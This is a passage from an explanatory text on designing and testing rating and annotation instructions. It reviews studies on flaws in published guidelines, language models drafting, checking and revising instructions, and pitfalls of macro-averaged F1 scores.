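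Tests on people can also show which criterion to revise next. In a separate part of their study, Ariel and Laban had two people score 80 chatbot answers for different kinds of flattery. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.69 for accepting the user's framing of a situation but 0.31 for validating the user. A team with those results would do better to work on the "validation" criterion than to rewrite all the instructions. It might find that the definition is vague, or that people differ about when sympathy becomes flattery.

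### The checks applied to Ruan and colleagues' instructions

The instructions that Ruan and colleagues gave their four students make a good test case, because the paper prints them in full. A cold read would quickly find that the switch from "Inflexible Instructions" to "Lack of adaptability" isn't the only change of name. All seven specific flaws have new names in the labelling step, which appear to match up like this:

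| Name in the definitions | Name in the labelling step |
|---|---|
| Ethical Issues | Neglecting Ethical Implications |
| Unconscious Bias | Bias |
| Ambiguous Definition | Definition Ambiguity |
| Unclear Rating | Lack of Rating Scale |
| Edge Cases | Insufficient Coverage |
| Prior Knowledge | Assuming Prior Knowledge |
| Inflexible Instructions | Lack of adaptability |

Some of these changes are harmless, but "Lack of Rating Scale" is narrower than "Unclear Rating". Instructions that ask for a score from 1 to 5 without explaining the numbers have a scale, but their rating is unclear by the definition. A student who went by "Lack of Rating Scale" could leave the label off, and Unclear Rating was one of the two most common flaws in the audit. Similarly, "Lack of adaptability" leaves out needless complexity, which is part of the definition of Inflexible Instructions.

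The printed text also includes no directions for what to do when a set of instructions has no flaws. It tells students to click all the flaws they find and then submit. The paper reports that students could choose "None", so they must have learned this from the interface or the training. The option mattered because 52 of the 227 published texts turned out to have no flaws.

An interviewer who asked a new reader "Which labels would you click for this one?" would probably expose a problem with the last worked example, in which raters choose between two translations. The example is labeled Definition Ambiguity and Assuming Prior Knowledge. According to the explanation below it, neither label applies and the real flaw is Lack of Rating Scale. The heading, "Negative examples", could mean that the labels are ones a careless student might wrongly choose, but the text doesn't explain this, and the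 positive example uses the same "Label" line for correct answers.

Ruan and colleagues did use a ten-text quiz with an 80 percent pass mark, but its difficulty depends on how they calculated accuracy. If they scored each of the eight labels separately, a student who clicked nothing would get seven of the eight right, or 88 percent, on a text with one flaw. If they required all eight labels to match, the same student would fail. It is unclear from the paper which method they used. The students' later agreement was high enough that it's very unlikely any of them passed by leaving answers blank.

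It also suggests that they worked out what the names meant. Their online training meeting covered examples of each flaw and how to interpret the guidelines, and it ended with questions. They could post further questions on a discussion board. The training may well have fixed every problem described here, in which case the data would be sound but the written guidelines would be incomplete.

Ruan and colleagues publish their instructions partly to encourage others to do the same, so other researchers could realistically reuse them. To test the instructions, two newcomers could label 30 of the published texts using only the printed pages, then compare their labels with the students'. If the newcomers' labels differed from the students' mainly on Unclear Rating and Inflexible Instructions, the changed names would be the first thing to fix.

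## Using language models to draft and check instructions

A pilot with six raters can take a full working day in total, while a language model can process the same instructions in seconds. Ruan and colleagues put the cost of checking one text for flaws at about two cents. A model can also write the first draft, or do the rating task itself so that its mistakes help locate weak wording. Researchers have tried all three uses, but the main studies did not then have people rate AI outputs using the resulting text.

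### Drafts from GPT-3.5

Ruan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write evaluation instructions for 12 kinds of task, such as summarization and code generation. They used five prompts, each of which produced 48 drafts. For every task, they varied the type of evaluation (scoring one output or comparing two) and the word for the text ("guideline" or "instruction"). They removed one draft that wasn't about evaluation, which left 239. The students who labelled the published instructions also labelled these drafts, in random order.

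The paper reports each prompt's flawed drafts as a share of the drafts from all prompts, which makes every prompt look much better than it was. For the best prompt, it reports 9.6 percent, which is 23 of 239 drafts. But that prompt produced only 48 drafts, so 48 percent of its drafts had a flaw.

| Prompt | Share of all 239 drafts | Flawed drafts | Share of the prompt's own drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
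| Plain request | 13.8% | 33 | 69% |
| Plain request with criteria and a scale | 10.5% | 25 | 52% |
| Structured request | 10.9% | 26 | 54% |
| Structured request with criteria and a scale | 9.6% | 23 | 48% |
| The same, with a warning about flaws | 12.6% | 30 | 63% |

The last two prompts differ only in the warning to avoid seven flaws. The warning seems to have made the drafts worse, though with 48 drafts per prompt the difference could be chance. It named flaws such as "lack of adaptability" without defining them, so it may have given the model very little information.

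Of the 239 drafts, 137 (57 percent) had a flaw, compared with 77 percent of the published instructions. The comparison is biased in the model's favour because the model was prompted to write instructions for "the Summarization task" in general, with no particular documents, software or raters. The published instructions had to deal with real data, so there was more to leave out, such as an explanation of a tool.

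Published instructions also more often assumed prior knowledge or neglected unusual cases, while GPT-3.5 more often wrote inflexible instructions. This is weak evidence of the familiar trade-off between unstated knowledge and rigid wording, because at most about 14 of the 466 texts were inflexible. Even if GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, they made up only 6 percent of its drafts.

These figures come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they can't show how often a current model's drafts are flawed. But no model, however capable, can include a decision that the team made in a meeting unless someone tells it. A request for "instructions for rating helpfulness" will produce a fluent page that leaves out how this team scores a refusal with a safe alternative. A better request would include the purpose of the ratings, a description of the raters, notes of past decisions and a few items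 that are hard to rate.

### Checking a text for flaws

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the flaws that the students had marked. Their shortest prompt listed the names of the eight flaws and told the model to reply with the ones it found, or "None". They tried adding definitions of the flaws, a request to reason step by step, and seven short worked examples, in every combination, for a total of eight prompts. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same period as GPT-3.5, did best with all three additions, and they recommend this method.

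They scored the answers mainly by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are right. Recall is the share of flawed texts that it catches, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a single flaw, the "macro" version of each score is the average of two results, one for the texts that have the flaw and one for the texts that don't. This average can make a useless detector look half decent. Suppose 12 of 100 texts assume prior knowledge, and a detector never reports the flaw:

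| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 texts without the flaw | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 texts with the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Macro average** | **0.44** | **0.50** | **0.47** |

The detector classifies 88 of the 100 texts correctly, so its accuracy is 0.88. Text-davinci-003 got exactly these four scores for Prior Knowledge with the shortest prompt, so it almost certainly never reported the flaw.

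The recommended prompt raised macro-F1 for Prior Knowledge only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49, and accuracy fell to 0.86. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many flawed texts the detector caught. If r is the share of flawed texts it caught and s is the share of sound texts it passed, its macro-recall of 0.51 means that r + s = 1.02, and its accuracy of 0.86 means that 0.12r + 0.88s = 0.86. These equations give r ≈ 0.05, so the detector caught about one in twenty of the texts that assumed prior knowledge, perhaps 3 out of 56. The published scores are rounded and slightly inconsistent, but no reasonable correction would make this a good result.

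Another model in the study, Falcon-7B, answered "None" to everything, so Ruan and colleagues considered its answers invalid and left it out of the scores. It would have been more accurate on Prior Knowledge than the method they recommend.

For Inflexible Instructions, the recommended method had a macro-F1 of 0.65. The same arithmetic suggests that it caught about a third of the inflexible texts, of which there were at most about 14. The score therefore depends on at most five correct detections, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.49 is weak evidence that rigidity is easier to detect than missing knowledge.

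GPT-3.5 did better at catching inflexible texts when the prompt had worked examples but no definitions or step-by-step reasoning. It caught about nine in ten and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the others. Because the flaw was so rare, only about one in eight flagged texts was actually inflexible. The prompt's macro-F1 was 0.58, lower than the recommended method's, but a writer checking a single draft might well prefer it, because dismissing a false alarm takes only a minute or two and a missed inflexible rule could spoil a thousand ratings.

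All these scores use the students' labels as the correct answers. For the *BiSECT* table, whose deductions can exceed the 100 points available, text-davinci-003 gave the same two labels as the students, which the paper presents as a complete success. A detector that also labelled the table inflexible would have scored lower for identifying a real problem.

Ruan and colleagues did not test GPT-4, because of the cost, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Anyone who tests a newer detector should report recall and false alarms for each flaw as well as accuracy, next to the scores of a detector that reports nothing. When Mei and colleagues used a newer model to extract facts from papers, they kept only its answers to questions it had answered correctly more than 75 percent of the time in a check of 125 papers. This is sensible for questions with a fairly even mix of answers,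 but a detector that never reported prior knowledge would easily pass the same check.

Ruan and colleagues recommend having a model draft the instructions, revising the draft by their ten principles, and then running the detector. They tested drafting and detection separately and did not measure whether the whole routine leads to better ratings. *Thomson* also advises checking instructions against the eight flaws, and cites their study and a 2024 post by one of its own contributors, Fangyi Yu, on building annotation guidelines with language models. A team using such a routine could measure its effect by giving some raters the unscreened draft and others the screened one.

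### Studying a model's mistakes

A team can have a model follow the instructions and see where it goes wrong, instead of asking for its opinion of them. Tai and Li developed this into a five-step audit for political science codebooks, so their evidence is about labelling texts, not rating AI outputs.

1. **Screen the categories.** The model labels a development sample of texts that already have reference labels. The researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category, and pick out any category that is clearly the worst or has a large gap between precision and recall.
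2. **Locate the errors.** They tabulate which categories the model confuses with which.
3. **Find the cause.** A person reads five to ten of the affected texts for each major confusion and decides whether the fault lies with the model, the reference labels or the codebook's wording, or whether the codebook would need a new rule that its concepts don't settle.
4. **Revise.** The researchers change only wording that caused the same problem in most of the texts they read, one entry at a time.
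5. **Test on new texts.** The model labels a separate sample with the old and new versions.

One of Tai and Li's two codebooks sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worst on the category "Other", labelling 30 percent of the reports that belonged there as assassinations. The definition of assassination required a deliberate target, but a clarification applied the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". Like the citation rule, this wording is over-rigid because it treats a common sign of assassination as sufficient proof. Tai and Li limited the clarification to cases where the report shows that someone singled out the victim. The entry for "Other" had covered whatever didn't fit elsewhere, so they also rewrote it to state when the label applies.

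On 1,045 new reports, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "Other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, which the model had sometimes labelled "Other". It also rose from 0.746 to 0.779 for assassination, though that could be chance. The average over all 12 categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so other categories must have lost most of what these three gained. The share of government attacks on civilians that the model found fell from 33 to 26 percent.

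That last category also shows why the third step needs a person. The model had done badly on it from the start, and an automatic reviser would probably have rewritten the entry. When Tai and Li read the texts, they found that nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts had different reference labels. They left the wording alone because no rule could reproduce contradictory labels. For the same reason, the later fall in that category may not mean much.

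In the second codebook, on credit-claiming, fixing the conflicting rule about "must" and "should" helped a little. Before the fix, the model had put 70 statements from the development sample in the Descriptive category, and 29 of them belonged elsewhere. After the fix, it used that category less. The gains did not carry over to a second model, Gemma-4-31B, although the revisions to the violence codebook did help that model.

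Tai and Li also give a way to estimate how many new items such a test needs. Suppose a revision corrects d of n items and spoils none. The improvement is d/n and its standard error is roughly √d/n, so their ratio is about √d. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, the ratio must be about 2.8, so d must be about 8. If the faulty rule affects 8 percent of items, the team needs about 100 items. If it affects only poems, and 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are poems, the team needs about 400 items, or a sample with extra poems.

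The audit should work in much the same way for ratings of AI outputs. A model that follows the citation rule will give a birthday poem 1 out of 5. If a careful expert gave it 5, someone can trace the disagreement to the rule. But if the people who supplied the reference ratings obeyed the same rule, they and the model will agree on 1, and the audit won't reveal the problem. Reference ratings should come from people who can depart from the written rules and explain why.

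### Letting a model revise the instructions

Tai and Li leave the diagnosis and the rewriting to people. Kim and colleagues tried to automate both in their 2025 study of disease names in medical abstracts. GPT-4o marked the names in five sample abstracts, a program compared its annotations with the reference labels, and GPT-4o then analysed the discrepancies and updated the guidelines. In another version, a human expert made the changes after reading the model's report.

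An answer counted as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words and chose the right category out of four. F1 was 0.36 with a short prompt, 0.46 with the original guidelines, 0.50 with the model's revisions and 0.58 with the expert's. The expert's advantage came from the categories. When Kim and colleagues checked only the marked words, F1 was 0.73 with the model's revisions and 0.71 with the expert's. Compared with the original guidelines, the expert's revision raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.51 for disease names used as modifiers, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families", but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.07 for phrases that name several diseases at once.

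Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, repeated the idea with newer models and three sets of medical abstracts. The model compares its errors with cases it got right, states the pattern, turns it into a rule with an explicit exception, and inserts the rule into the guidelines. The loop stops when a revision no longer helps. It worked from 10 abstracts, and the researchers measured the result on 100 others. These are the F1 scores for two of the sets, NCBI Disease (the one from the earlier study) and BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases):

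| Abstracts and model | Short prompt | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guidelines people had already written. The automatic revisions added 0.01 to 0.03. These gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three sets, less consistently so for GPT-5, and not for DeepSeek.

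One of the new rules shows why instructions that help a model may not help a person. GPT-5 often failed to mark conditions that appear in a list, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy and rash". The rule written to fix this is headed "Annotate coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements as DiseaseClass". It reduced missed mentions of this category in the 10 abstracts from 7 to 1, though the revision also introduced some false alarms. But a human annotator would need to know grammatical terms to understand the heading, so the model filled one gap with instructions that require a different kind of prior knowledge. "Mark every condition in a list" would have told people most of what they need.

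Zhang and colleagues start from human ratings instead of a model's errors. A model rates a story several times, explaining its reasoning each time, and the researchers keep only the explanations that lead to the person's score. A model then uses these explanations to write expanded rating instructions. This could help recover criteria that raters applied but nobody wrote down. However, a model can reach a person's score for reasons the person never had. And if the raters all thought groundedness meant truth, the expanded instructions would probably contain the same mistake.

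### Whether models know too much to notice gaps

A serious objection to using models as test readers is that a model has read far more than any rater and so, like an expert, may fill a gap in the instructions without any sign that the gap is there. For example, a good current model told to "rate accuracy from 1 to 5" will recognise that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Because it makes no error, an audit of its errors won't reveal that lay raters can't do the task.

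Text-davinci-003 caught one in twenty texts with the Prior Knowledge flaw, which fits this worry but doesn't prove much. The model was a weak detector in general, and its prompt contained only the instructions, with no description of the people who would use them. Whether "polymorphism" needs explaining depends entirely on who those people are, so a human specialist given the same prompt would also have had to guess.

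Tai and Li provide more direct evidence. They replaced the category names in the violence codebook with codes such as L001 but kept the definitions. F1 for "Other" dropped from 0.404 to 0.235 because the model had been relying on the ordinary meaning of the word "other" to make up for a poor definition. With the revised entries, it scored 0.416 without the name, close to its original score with the name. They also cite several studies in which models relied on category names or prior associations instead of the definitions supplied. Any team can easily run the same test. If a model rates "groundedness" just as well when the instructions call it "quality 3", the definition probably gives the model enough information.

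The opposing evidence concerns a project's conventions, which general knowledge doesn't supply. GPT-5 presumably knows more medicine than most annotators, but its F1 on disease names rose from 0.46 to 0.73 when it was given the guidelines, so they must have contained information it lacked. Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps mainly to differences between the project's conventions and the model's own reading of the text.

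A model's prior knowledge can even help expose a missing convention, because it leads the model to a confident answer that differs from the project's. "Adenomatous polyposis coli" names both a disease and the gene that causes it. The original annotators marked it as a disease, while GPT-4o tended to skip it, apparently because the term is better known as the gene. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues remark that experts annotating the same abstracts today would probably treat it as a gene. Someone therefore has to decide again how to label the term, and a revision that only made the model match the old labels would hide that need.

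The credit-claiming codebook may be a similar case. The low agreement score for its released text probably came from a language model. If so, the model's general knowledge may not have been enough to work out what the trained coders had agreed among themselves.

The objection is therefore strong for knowledge of a subject and fairly weak for a team's private rules. Words like "grounded" fall in between. A current model is likely to know the technical meaning and apply it correctly, so its ratings won't show that people read the word differently. But a model that knows a term could still predict how others will misread it, just as a good teacher can predict students' mistakes. The user has to ask for that prediction: "The raters are adults with no technical training. For each term, list what they might think it means, and describe an answer that would get a different score under each meaning."

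A team can test whether a model finds missing definitions by deleting some on purpose. It could take 20 sound sets of instructions and delete one definition from each of ten, removing a technical term from five and one of the team's own rules from the other five. The team then runs the model on all 20, once with a description of the raters in the prompt and once without. If the model reports the missing team rules but not the missing technical terms, its technical knowledge makes it a poor substitute for a rater. If adding the description fixes this, the earlier failures came from the prompt. The ten unaltered sets show how often the model reports gaps that don't exist, which matters because a model asked to find problems will usually report some.

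Even a model that passes can only suggest how people might misread a text. Its list of likely misreadings is most useful before a pilot, when the team can turn each one into an item and find out whether real raters make that mistake.
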